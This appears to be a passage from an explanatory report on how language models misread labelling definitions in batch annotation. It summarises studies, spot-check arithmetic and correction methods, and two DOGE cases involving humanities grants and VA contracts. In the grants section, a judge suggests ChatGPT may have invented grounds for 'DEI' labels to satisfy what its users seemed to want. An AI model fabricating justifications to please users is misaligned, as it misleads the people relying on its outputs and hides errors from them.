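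### Label names against definitions

A toxicity definition and the word "toxic" usually apply to similar texts, so the swaps above cannot fully separate the effect of the definition from that of the word. Halterman and Keith separated the two effects by renaming the categories. They tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a dataset of news reports about political violence in Pakistan with a 12-category codebook.

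One test replaced each label name with a neutral one such as "LABEL_1" but kept the definitions. Another shuffled the names so that every definition appeared under the wrong one. A model that relied only on the definitions would do as well in both tests as with the original names, but both models did worse.

They also added an exclusion rule to the codebook, which said that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the documents. Each model saw all four combinations of original and altered codebooks and documents. To pass, it had to reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant were present. Both models performed poorly. This test is closer to the manager's problem than the shuffled-names test is, because her rule about fees is also an exclusion.

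Halterman and Keith then removed parts of the codebook and measured the effect on Mistral-7B's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The model scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the names, and 0.20 with only the names and one-sentence definitions. The definitions helped as part of the full codebook but seem to have lowered the score when added to the names alone. Halterman and Keith caution against generalizing from this result, which comes from one model on one dataset.

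A model can choose a label that conflicts with the written definition. Mistral-7B classified a party manifesto's call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category. In another case, the first sentence of a news report contained the word "rally", and the model chose the rally category for an event that fitted the definition of a demonstration.

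Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found large differences between models. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They gave the models plainly false definitions, such as that a "contradiction" is a sentence that must be true if the first one is. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, Llama-3's score fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with false ones, while Phi-3's barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.22. GPT-4 declined to answer, which a yes-or-no filter might have recorded as a "no".

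### Definitions against labelled examples

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the shuffling test on a larger scale and recorded whether each answer matched the supplied definition, the original codebook, or neither. If the definition of a riot appears under the name "assassination", then for a report of a riot, the answer "assassination" matches the supplied definition and "riot" matches the original codebook. Any other category matches neither.

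They tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents from each of three political datasets, using ten different shuffles. The averages were as follows.

| Dataset | Matched the supplied definition | Matched the original label | Another category | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

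On every dataset, the model's answers matched the original label more often than the supplied definition. They matched the supplied definition little more often than random guessing would, which is about 13%, 8% and 2% of the time with 8, 12 and 49 categories. But on two of the datasets, most answers matched neither the original label nor the supplied definition, so the model's use of its own concept explains only part of the result there.

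The larger Llama-3.3-70B did somewhat better in a smaller test with one shuffle and 200 documents from each dataset. On both protests and violence, it matched the supplied definition 24.5% of the time and the original label about twice as often. On the manifestos, it never matched the supplied definition and matched the original label 49.5% of the time.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on human-labelled examples, is a common way to improve a labelling model. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, and all six fine-tuned models became more accurate under the normal codebook. Under the shuffled codebooks, agreement with the original labels rose by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the supplied definitions fell or did not reliably change in five of the six cases, and rose by only 2 points in the other. The training had mainly taught the models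 to reproduce the original labels. If a team fine-tunes a model on last year's labels and then revises its codebook, the model may therefore keep labelling by the old definitions.

Labelled examples in the prompt have a similar effect. For each new document, the researchers added the most similar training texts and their labels to the prompt. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on the reports from Pakistan. Copying the most common label among the retrieved texts, without using a language model, achieved 93% of the gain on these reports and 75% of the gain on the manifestos.

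They then shuffled the definitions but left the original labels on the examples. Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions was only 0.021 to 0.025 across the three datasets. When they changed the labels on the same examples to match the new definitions, F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. So the model could use an unfamiliar pairing of names and definitions when the examples illustrated it, but rarely did so from the definitions alone.

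The manager could run into this by accident. Suppose her prompt includes the message about paying £6 to deliver a pair of socks, labelled "yes". If she later adds a sentence excluding fees but forgets to change the example, the two will contradict each other. These results suggest that the example may well have more influence.

### Accuracy and adherence to the rules

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a codebook that improves a model's accuracy also makes the model follow the codebook's rules more closely. The model had to read a news report and choose one of 15 categories for what one political actor did to another. The rules draw finer distinctions than everyday usage. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding.

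Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, averaged an F1 of 0.457 on 1,033 examples when given only the category names. Short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. A fuller codebook helped all four models.

The researchers then reversed the order of the categories for 312 of the examples. The order carries no meaning, so the labels should have stayed the same, but 21.2% changed. Average accuracy was almost the same before and after, at 61.9% and 62.5%, because about as many labels became correct as became incorrect. Accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the effect of order.

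When the researchers shuffled the category names, F1 against the supplied definitions was only 0.105 with the short codebook and 0.081 with the fuller one. In one case, the definition of a threat appeared under the name "aid", but a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree was still labelled as a threat. However, the researchers left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, so the models received conflicting directions. He and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot isolate the effect of familiar names. The reordering test does not have this flaw, so it is better evidence that a model's accuracy and its adherence to the definitions can differ.

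Models that grade text on a numbered scale show a related weakness. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbers on the scale but kept the description of each level. After they converted the scores back, agreement had fallen or failed to improve in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark.

### When the reference labels are wrong

All the accuracy figures above treat the human labels as correct, but human labellers also have their own concepts and may not apply the written definition consistently. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of unclear codebooks, points out that reference labels may contain errors or follow conventions that the written rules do not mention. A model that follows the codebook exactly would then be marked wrong wherever the labels depart from it.

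Halterman and Keith found such cases when they checked some of Mistral-7B's answers by hand. Of 50 reports on US protests, they judged the human label wrong in 10% and the model's reasoning or understanding wrong in 26%. The samples were small, but they suggest that a sizeable minority of apparent model errors may be errors in the data.

Errors in the human labels weaken the evidence for decision stickiness in particular. If a model is confident and right but the human label is wrong, a better prompt should not change its answer, yet the rescue rate counts this as a failure. Casanova and colleagues repeated their analysis on a dataset designed to reduce label bias, and the rescue rate was still below 40% for every model. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though this result does not show how much they contribute.

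Imperfect labels may also explain why some borrowed definitions raised accuracy. Under Jigsaw's official definition, a comment qualifies if it is rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, which is hard to judge from the comment alone. The people who labelled the comments may have looked for insults and swearing instead, which OLID's definition explicitly mentions. Casanova and colleagues raise this possibility in general terms. They also suggest that the models' training may keep accuracy fairly stable even when the definition is poor, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

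### What newer models do with real definitions

Shuffling the names is a severe test, and failing it does not always indicate a flaw in the model. A person who saw the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" might assume a printing error and keep using the words normally. None of these studies compares the models with people given the same shuffled codebook. Mishra and colleagues also note that their test measures whether a model accepts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary for a category. The manager needs a model that can learn a new boundary, because she wants "delivery complaint" to mean something slightly narrower than usual.

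*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) is closer to her situation and uses much newer models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5). The study changed only the definition of a concept, such as protest, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Across six concepts, sensitivity to the definition ranged from 2.9% to 61.0%. To measure the effect of wording alone, the study also paraphrased definitions without changing their meaning, which gave values from 1.4% to 22.2%. Changing the meaning always had the larger effect, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

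So newer models respond to what a definition means. The result doesn't establish that they respond by the right amount, since a model could make only half the label changes that a new definition requires and still appear sensitive to it. In some cases, paraphrasing also has a large enough effect to matter to anyone who rewrites an instruction for clarity.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), which used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts for GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.5 397B and a smaller version of each. The models reached 82% to 88% agreement with human labels. In one task, recognising promises in chat messages, the choice of model explained most of the variation in accuracy. In the other two, which used a technical scale for how many steps ahead a player reasons about the other players, the detail of the instructions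 mattered about as much as the choice of model. The larger models made better use of the extra detail, while the smaller ones gained little and sometimes did worse.

This fits the idea that a definition has more influence when the model has no strong everyday concept to compete with it. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between the two, because the codebooks used terms in fairly ordinary ways. The researchers also scored the models only on texts where two human annotators had agreed, which excluded many of the borderline cases that codebooks are meant to settle. Turning on the models' reasoning did not reliably improve the results, so it can't be relied on to make up for a missing definition.

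In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 increasingly detailed versions of a moderation policy for the social network Bluesky. Most labels stayed the same, and those that changed mostly moved between related categories, such as "rude" and "intolerant". The researchers regard this as a sign of stable, sensible behaviour. But a label could stay the same either because the model was already applying the detailed rule or because the added detail had no effect. Telling these apart requires labels that have been checked against the policy.

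Even the older models changed their labels when the definition changed, and newer ones can use long codebooks well, so the evidence doesn't support the strong claim that models ignore definitions. It does support the weaker claim that a definition competes with the category's name, the examples in the prompt and any earlier training on old labels. A good accuracy score can't show which of these produced the answers. The worst failures to follow definitions come from small or older models under artificial conditions, so they are a poor guide to how large the failures would be in a model from late 2026.

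To test her exclusion, the manager needs complaints about fees, drivers and damaged boxes from customers whose parcels arrived on time. If the model still flags many of these complaints when the exclusion is in the prompt, she should check her examples and the category name before adding another sentence to the definition.

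## Why batch outputs hide a misreading

The shop manager will test how her filter treats delivery fees only if she already suspects a problem. The finished table gives her little reason to suspect one, because each of its 10,000 rows has a "yes" or "no" and nothing looks wrong.

### Valid answers and missing questions

Software can check that every row has an answer and that each answer is a permitted value. A "yes" for a complaint about fees passes both checks. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, the open model Llama 3.3 70B returned a correctly formatted answer for every document in two collections of political texts, but in one collection it recognised only 42% of the documents that people had labelled "other".

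Before language models, the people labelling data usually exposed a vague instruction early by asking about it. If they were labelling news reports about protests, they would ask whether labour strikes count or how many people must be present, and the researcher had to answer and add the answers to the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that models remove this pressure to clarify because they can "fail silently", producing plausible labels from the word "protest" alone. Most pipelines give the model no way to ask questions, so the person managing the pipeline never learns that the instruction was unclear.

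### Rows that look right one at a time

Suppose the manager opens the row with the message about paying £6 to deliver a pair of socks. The customer is complaining about delivery and the label is "yes", which fits the instruction the manager wrote. To notice the problem, she has to compare the label with what she needs for her report, which is harder to keep in mind than the instruction when she is skimming.

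Differing definitions of a protest also hide misreadings. In a comparison by Halterman and Keith, a report that angry young people smashed shop windows counts as a protest under ACE, a scheme for extracting events from text, but not under ACLED, a dataset on political violence, which excludes events where the participants are violent. Either label looks reasonable to someone who sees only the report and the word "protest". The model's stated confidence doesn't reveal the error, because it stays about as high when the definition is wrong.

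Some contradictions are noticeable only when similar records are read side by side. *When F1 Is Not Enough* found several among human labels for news reports from Pakistan. One report described security forces demolishing the houses of suspected militants and was labeled an attack on civilians. Another described aircraft bombing suspected militants' hideouts in the same district and was labeled an attack on combatants. Neither report mentioned casualties or a two-sided fight. A reader who saw only one of them would probably have accepted its label.

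### Errors that repeat

An attentive reader may notice random errors through inconsistencies, such as different labels on two similar messages. A consistent misreading gives similar messages the same label every time. Running the filter again produces the same table, which may increase the manager's confidence in it.

A group of people would probably have been less consistent, and their disagreements would have been useful. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Their alpha for one codebook was only about 0.27, a clear sign that its rules needed work, and this sign would be missing if a single model had done the labelling.

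### Totals instead of decisions

The manager may never open the rows, because she needs only one number for her report. The pipeline gives her 1,200 complaints, or 12% of messages. To see that this is 50% too high, she would need an independent figure, such as the courier's count of late parcels. If she had a reliable one, she might not have needed the filter.

Later steps take her further from the individual decisions. A chart of complaints by month, or a summary of what customers say about delivery, combines complaints about late parcels with those about fees and wet boxes. The summary might at least mention fees, but the chart shows only monthly totals.

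### What a spot check can find

Reading a random sample of rows is the obvious safeguard, and some simple arithmetic shows how well it works. If a misreading affects a share p of the records, the chance that n random records include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The reader also has to recognise the misreading when she meets it. If she does so with probability d for each affected record, the chance that she notices nothing is

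(1 − pd)ⁿ

In the delivery example, unwanted messages are easy to find. They make up 440 of the 1,200 flagged messages, or 37%, so if the manager reads ten flagged messages, there is about a 99% chance that she sees at least one. The wanted messages that the filter missed are much harder to find, because there are only 40 among the 8,800 unflagged messages. If she reads 50 unflagged messages, there is about an 80% chance that she sees none of them.

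For a 95% chance of noticing at least one affected record, she needs n to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd).

| Affected records | Share p | Chance that 50 records include none | Records needed if she recognises every case | Records needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted messages among the flagged | 36.7% | Almost zero | 7 | 15 |
| An error affecting one record in 50 | 2% | 36% | 149 | 299 |
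| Missed messages among the unflagged | 0.45% | 80% | 658 | 1,317 |

Even an easy check can fail when d is low. If the manager recognises only one unwanted message in five, because each looks like an ordinary delivery complaint, she has a 47% chance of reading ten flagged rows without noticing a problem. d probably depends on how clearly she has her purpose in mind, so she could raise it by writing down what the count is for before she starts.

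She can also raise p. Suppose she searches the unflagged messages for "parcel" and gets 400 results, including 30 of the 40 missed complaints. That raises p to 7.5%, so 39 messages are enough. But the search will not find customers who wrote "my order never came".

One affected record might be a random slip, so it doesn't establish a pattern. If an error affects 2% of records, the chance of finding at least two cases among 149 records is about 80%.

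Showing that a new instruction fixes the problem takes a larger sample, and *When F1 Is Not Enough* derives a rule of thumb for its size. Suppose the new wording corrects k of n records and spoils none. Accuracy then rises by k/n, with a standard error of about √k/n, so the improvement is about √k standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, √k must be about 2.8, so k must be about 8. If the error affects a fraction p of records, the sample therefore needs about 8/p records, or 400 when p is 2%.

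### What agreement scores leave out

A more careful team labels a few hundred records by hand and measures how often the model agrees. For the manager's filter, overall agreement is 95.2% and F1 is 0.76, but neither number shows why the model disagrees with the hand labels.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* proposes an audit that sorts disagreements by their source. The model may have ignored a clear rule. The codebook may lack the rule or contain two that conflict. Or the human label may be faulty. A better model or prompt can help with an ignored rule, but a missing rule needs new wording, and a faulty label needs correcting. (The audit sets aside a further group of cases, in which any new rule would change the concept itself and experts have to decide.)

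The audit begins by scoring each category separately and tabulating which categories the model confuses. A reviewer then reads five to ten documents for each common confusion, with the codebook, the human label and the model's answer. The team rewrites a rule only if most of those documents show the same fault in its wording, and tests the new version on documents it has not used before.

In the reports from Pakistan, Llama put 30% of the "other" cases under "assassination". The codebook defined an assassination as a deliberate, targeted killing, but a note extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds. After the researchers rewrote the entries for both categories, F1 on 1,045 new reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other". F1 for "riot" also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although they had not changed its entry. The average over all twelve categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, so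 a team that watched only the average would have missed both the misreading and the improvement after the rewrite.

The second collection contained statements by European leaders after EU summits, which the model had to sort by who received credit or blame. One part of the codebook treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" act as purely descriptive, while another allowed leaders to claim credit for future actions. Clarifying this raised F1 for shared credit from 0.59 to 0.65. The original human coders, who had several rounds of training, reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who, like a model, had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, which suggests that the original team relied partly on unwritten conventions.

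The model found only 46% of the cases labelled "attack on civilians". The reviewers traced this to inconsistent human labels, like those for the demolished houses, and did not change the codebook. New wording might have raised the score, but only by making the model reproduce the inconsistency.

The diagnoses depend on the reviewers' judgement of a few documents. A higher F1 shows only that the model matches the human labels more closely. A repair that helps one model may also not help another. A rewritten rule for shared credit raised F1 for that category by 0.044 with Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 0.029 with Llama.

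An agreement score hides a misreading completely when the human labellers share it. If the manager gives an assistant the same instruction, "flag complaints about delivery", he may well include complaints about delivery fees too. The filter would then score close to 1 even though it and the assistant were both applying a rule she doesn't want.

### How misreadings reach later conclusions

People often use labels to make comparisons, such as whether complaints rose after a change of courier. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human ones. They used 37 labelling tasks from published social science and 18 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o. They built 2,361 hypotheses from these tasks, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than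 Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis for a statistically significant difference, first with the human labels and then with each set of model labels.

Their overall measure of risk is

risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The false positive rate covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, while the other two rates cover hypotheses where the labels did show one. The formula therefore gives the two groups equal weight, however many hypotheses each contains.

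| Result compared with human labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed difference | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Reversed difference | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The smallest models' labels were hardly better than random ones on this measure. More accurate labels generally lowered the risk, but not reliably. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still had a risk of 50%. Users can also mislead themselves by trying several models and prompts and keeping the most interesting result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant one.

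These figures cover errors of every kind, including random ones, so they do not measure the harm misreadings do. For several models and tasks, though, the risk was higher than random errors would produce at the same F1, which suggests that systematic errors contributed. The test is also harsh on results near the significance threshold, because a few changed labels can move them across it. Baumann and colleagues found error rates approaching 70% for such results. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

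*Benchmark Illusion* shows the effect on the size and direction of particular findings. It reran two published studies with labels from eight models. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils in the United States. Human graders' scores for the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to the human one.

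The second study examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human labels indicated that it does, with a difference of about 0.24 in probability. Two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite result. gpt-oss-120B agreed with the original finding, but its labels differed from Gemma's on half of the news items. The models were probably applying different ideas of what it means to attribute news to an official.

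These two studies may not be typical, but a broader comparison found a similar pattern. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites an analysis of 14 published studies in which agreement between pairs of models (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and switching models sometimes changed whether a result was significant.

### What hand labels can correct

Statisticians have developed ways to correct such estimates with a small sample of human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes several, including prediction-powered inference, which for a simple percentage works as follows:

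corrected share = model's share − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose the manager labels 1,000 random messages herself. She flags about 80 of them and the model flags about 120, a gap of 4 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from the model's 12% gives the correct 8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. Her labels alone would give a margin of about 1.7 points, so the model's 10,000 labels add little precision here.

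Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of around 10% with just 100 human labels and no model, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Two correction methods reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

All these corrections assume that the human labels follow the intended reading. Halterman and Keith simulated what happens when the labels don't. In their simulation, peaceful protests raise an outcome by 1 and violent events lower it by 5. The researcher wants the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, so both the experts and the model count violent events as protests. Each of the 250 runs had 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels.

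The correction recovered the true effect on average when the codebook was complete, but with the incomplete codebook the estimate was wrong even when the model made almost no errors in applying it. The simulation's settings imply an estimate of about −0.54 instead of +1, so the protests would appear to have the opposite effect.

The size of that error depends on the strong assumption that the simulated labellers counted every violent event as a protest, even if it met no other part of the definition. If they had added only the violent events that otherwise qualified, the same settings would give about +0.95, which is almost right. A shared misreading does the most damage when it adds many records that are strongly related to the outcome. In the shop, fee complaints that jump after a price rise would meet both conditions.

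### Whether people would do better

The comparisons above mostly treat human labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues question this with evidence from newer models. They gave the same codebooks to the three human coders and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Paid online workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

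People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies with higher agreement, when two of the coders gave the same label, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time. When those two disagreed, the figure fell to 66%. The researchers then rewrote the codebook that had an alpha of 0.27, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too, although two small older ones got worse.

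This is good evidence against assuming that the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a human label. It also weakens the case for replacing a capable model with people who receive the same vague instruction. But the human benchmark was modest, because the coders had no training or practice round. A trained team would probably have agreed more.

The result seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues, who found no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so many tasks had perfect agreement, which left little variation for detecting a link. The two studies also measure different things. A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still bias a comparison if its errors fall mostly in one of the groups being compared. Equal agreement also doesn't mean that the model or the people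 share the user's intended reading.

For texts that remain unclear, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of a single figure. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as a "no" and the upper end as a "yes". If the manager treats the 440 complaints about fees, drivers and damaged boxes as ambiguous, her range runs from 7.6% to 12%, which includes the true 8%. The researchers use disagreement between models to help identify ambiguous texts, and check a random sample by hand because that signal is imperfect. If every model counts complaints about fees, the models won't disagree, and the range will be too narrow unless the person checking the sample realises that fees are open to question.

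## Two documented cases: humanities grants and veterans' contracts

Outsiders rarely see both a pipeline's prompt and its results. They can for two pipelines that US government staff ran in the spring of 2025, because one was revealed through a lawsuit and a source gave the other to journalists. Both came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created that January. Each pipeline relied on key terms that its author never defined. Each also produced written reasons for its labels, from which readers can roughly infer the rule the model applied.

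### The prompt about humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. In early 2025 its staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium or low for how far it promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or certain other subjects named in new presidential orders. They rated a grant "N/A" if it promoted none of these. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the "N/A" grants, which numbered 1,162 according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by organisations that sued over the cancelled grants.

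For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. ACLS (2026), from the same council, gives the full prompt, which also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". The ban suggests Fox had read earlier answers and disliked their style. Yet both phrases appear in answers the court later quoted, so either ChatGPT didn't follow the ban or those answers came from an earlier run.

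The prompt did not define DEI, and Fox admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge, McMahon (2026), also found that neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had read the grant applications. Both men and ChatGPT therefore had only a brief description to go on.

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He also marked as DEI every grant that staff had already flagged, with a note that the agency had identified it. The combined list contained 1,057 grants marked "Yes".

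McMahon's ruling confirms the figure of 1,057 but gives it right after a series of ChatGPT's answers, so a reader could easily mistake it for the number of grants ChatGPT flagged. The figure also includes grants that staff flagged, so dividing it by 1,162 would overstate how often ChatGPT answered "Yes". The American Council of Learned Societies also mentions about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If those were all the grants that got a "No", ChatGPT answered "Yes" for roughly 760 of the 1,162, or about two in three.

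### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

ChatGPT's explanations suggest that it applied two rules. Under one, a grant counted as DEI if its subject was a particular ethnic or religious group, or women. A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, got a "Yes" because the event had affected Black civil rights. An anthology of stories about the Holocaust got a "Yes" because the writers were Jewish.

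ChatGPT's answers on two similar grants illustrate this rule and show that ethnicity made the difference. One grant paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project recognised their contributions. The other brought together veterans, serving soldiers and people in West Texas to discuss war literature, and ChatGPT answered "No" because the project focused on veterans.

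The second rule was much looser and covered almost anything that ChatGPT could describe as sharing culture or improving understanding. McMahon gives these examples, among others:

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for a "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Digitising tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
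| Supporting a museum of ornamental metalwork | Promotes understanding and inclusivity in the field |
| Designing an exhibition at a whaling museum | Creates an inclusive experience |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Contributes to understanding Roman history and law |

The whaling museum had used the word "inclusive" in its own description, which may have been enough to trigger the label. The label is harder to explain for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, where ChatGPT's reason was only a summary of the project followed by "#DEI".

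McMahon chose these examples to show how incoherent the labels were, so they are not a random sample. She found hundreds of cases in which the reason was based solely on race, gender or a similar trait, but gave no count for the looser kind. The ruling is therefore evidence that ChatGPT applied both rules, but it can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT applied each.

McMahon also suggested why the reasons were so weak. She wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for calling grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy that demand. This is plausible, but nobody tested it in the case. If Fox started a new conversation for each grant, ChatGPT's input would not have included the earlier requests. It would still have included the words "at all", which invite a "Yes" for even a slight connection. ChatGPT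 also answered "No" for some grants, so the demand for grounds can't be the whole explanation.

### What the user wanted

Fox testified that he counted as DEI any grant about a specific minority group, which he described in terms of ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. By that definition, ChatGPT was right about the Colfax documentary, and Fox said he agreed with its answer. It was wrong about the Boston Pops tapes, which concern no such group. The first of ChatGPT's two rules was therefore close to what Fox meant, but the second did not match it.

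He may also have wanted to flag grants broadly. He testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI", and he ran it only on grants that the agency's staff had already cleared. Before meeting the agency's leaders, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He and Cavanaugh later also marked for cancellation most of the grants that had received a "No", and only about 40 grants from the four-year period remained.

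If Fox mainly wanted reasons to cancel grants, loose labels served that purpose almost as well as careful ones. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had seriously checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. The Boston Pops label was a mistake by the definition Fox gave under oath, but it is unclear whether he would have endorsed it if he had thought about it.

The question was also broader than the presidential order behind the review. The order required agencies to identify organisations that had received money to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, while Fox asked whether each project related to DEI at all. A documentary about a massacre can relate to race without advancing any such programme. This mismatch was in Fox's instruction, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have reproduced it.

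### The government's defence and the ruling

In court, the government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The government said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of each description, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". The government did not dispute that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection to DEI, and it regarded doing so as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders.

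McMahon rejected the attempt to separate the government from its software. She treated the classifications as the government's own because Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), she ruled against the government on 7 May 2026 and permanently barred it from giving effect to the cancellations. She held that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and ACLS (2026) reported that it had to comply with the ruling in the meantime.

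In the ruling, McMahon wrote of the labels that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because cancelling a grant for its perceived viewpoint was unlawful either way. A careful definition of DEI might have prevented the wrong label on the Boston Pops tapes, but it would not have made the cancellations lawful.

### "Direct patient care" at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the US armed forces. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, built a tool to find contracts the department could cancel. He labelled these contracts "MUNCHABLE". He was working under an order that gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and he finished a first version of the tool on his second day in the job. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of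 more than 2,000 flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing.

The tool's map step extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and a filter step then labeled the contract as munchable or not and gave a justification. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that Lavingia had not defined important terms, including "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant". He had told the model to flag anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". Some form of the phrase "direct patient care" appeared in nearly every justification.

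The model therefore flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices. Its output described the service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and as something staff could probably provide themselves. This reading of "direct" is reasonable, since an internet connection does not treat anyone, but a hospital system needs one. Lavingia told ProPublica that he did not want to cut contracts if that would make the department less efficient. His instruction had no exception for essential support, so underspecification caused the mismatch.

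The model flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly take over the work. It was following an explicit list of "easily insourced" tasks that Lavingia had written into the prompt. He conceded that outside firms might do some of these jobs better, but only after ProPublica asked him about the list.

The model flagged many contracts for audits and legal compliance, but these decisions are harder to classify because it is unclear whether the model violated an instruction or filled in a missing one. The prompt instructed it to distinguish such contracts from "soft services" but, as one expert noted, did not specify which kind to keep. In one case, the model described the work as essential for accurate medical records, then labeled it a soft service and marked it for cancellation.

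Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing results, but ProPublica found that the clarifications based on past errors all dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. He thought he had probably added one set after a colleague said, "It's not being aggressive enough." Such corrections can raise recall, but they do not improve precision and may well reduce it. They provide some evidence that DOGE wanted a broad sweep here too, though Lavingia's remarks about efficiency suggest that he did not want to flag everything.

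### Missing text and wrong values

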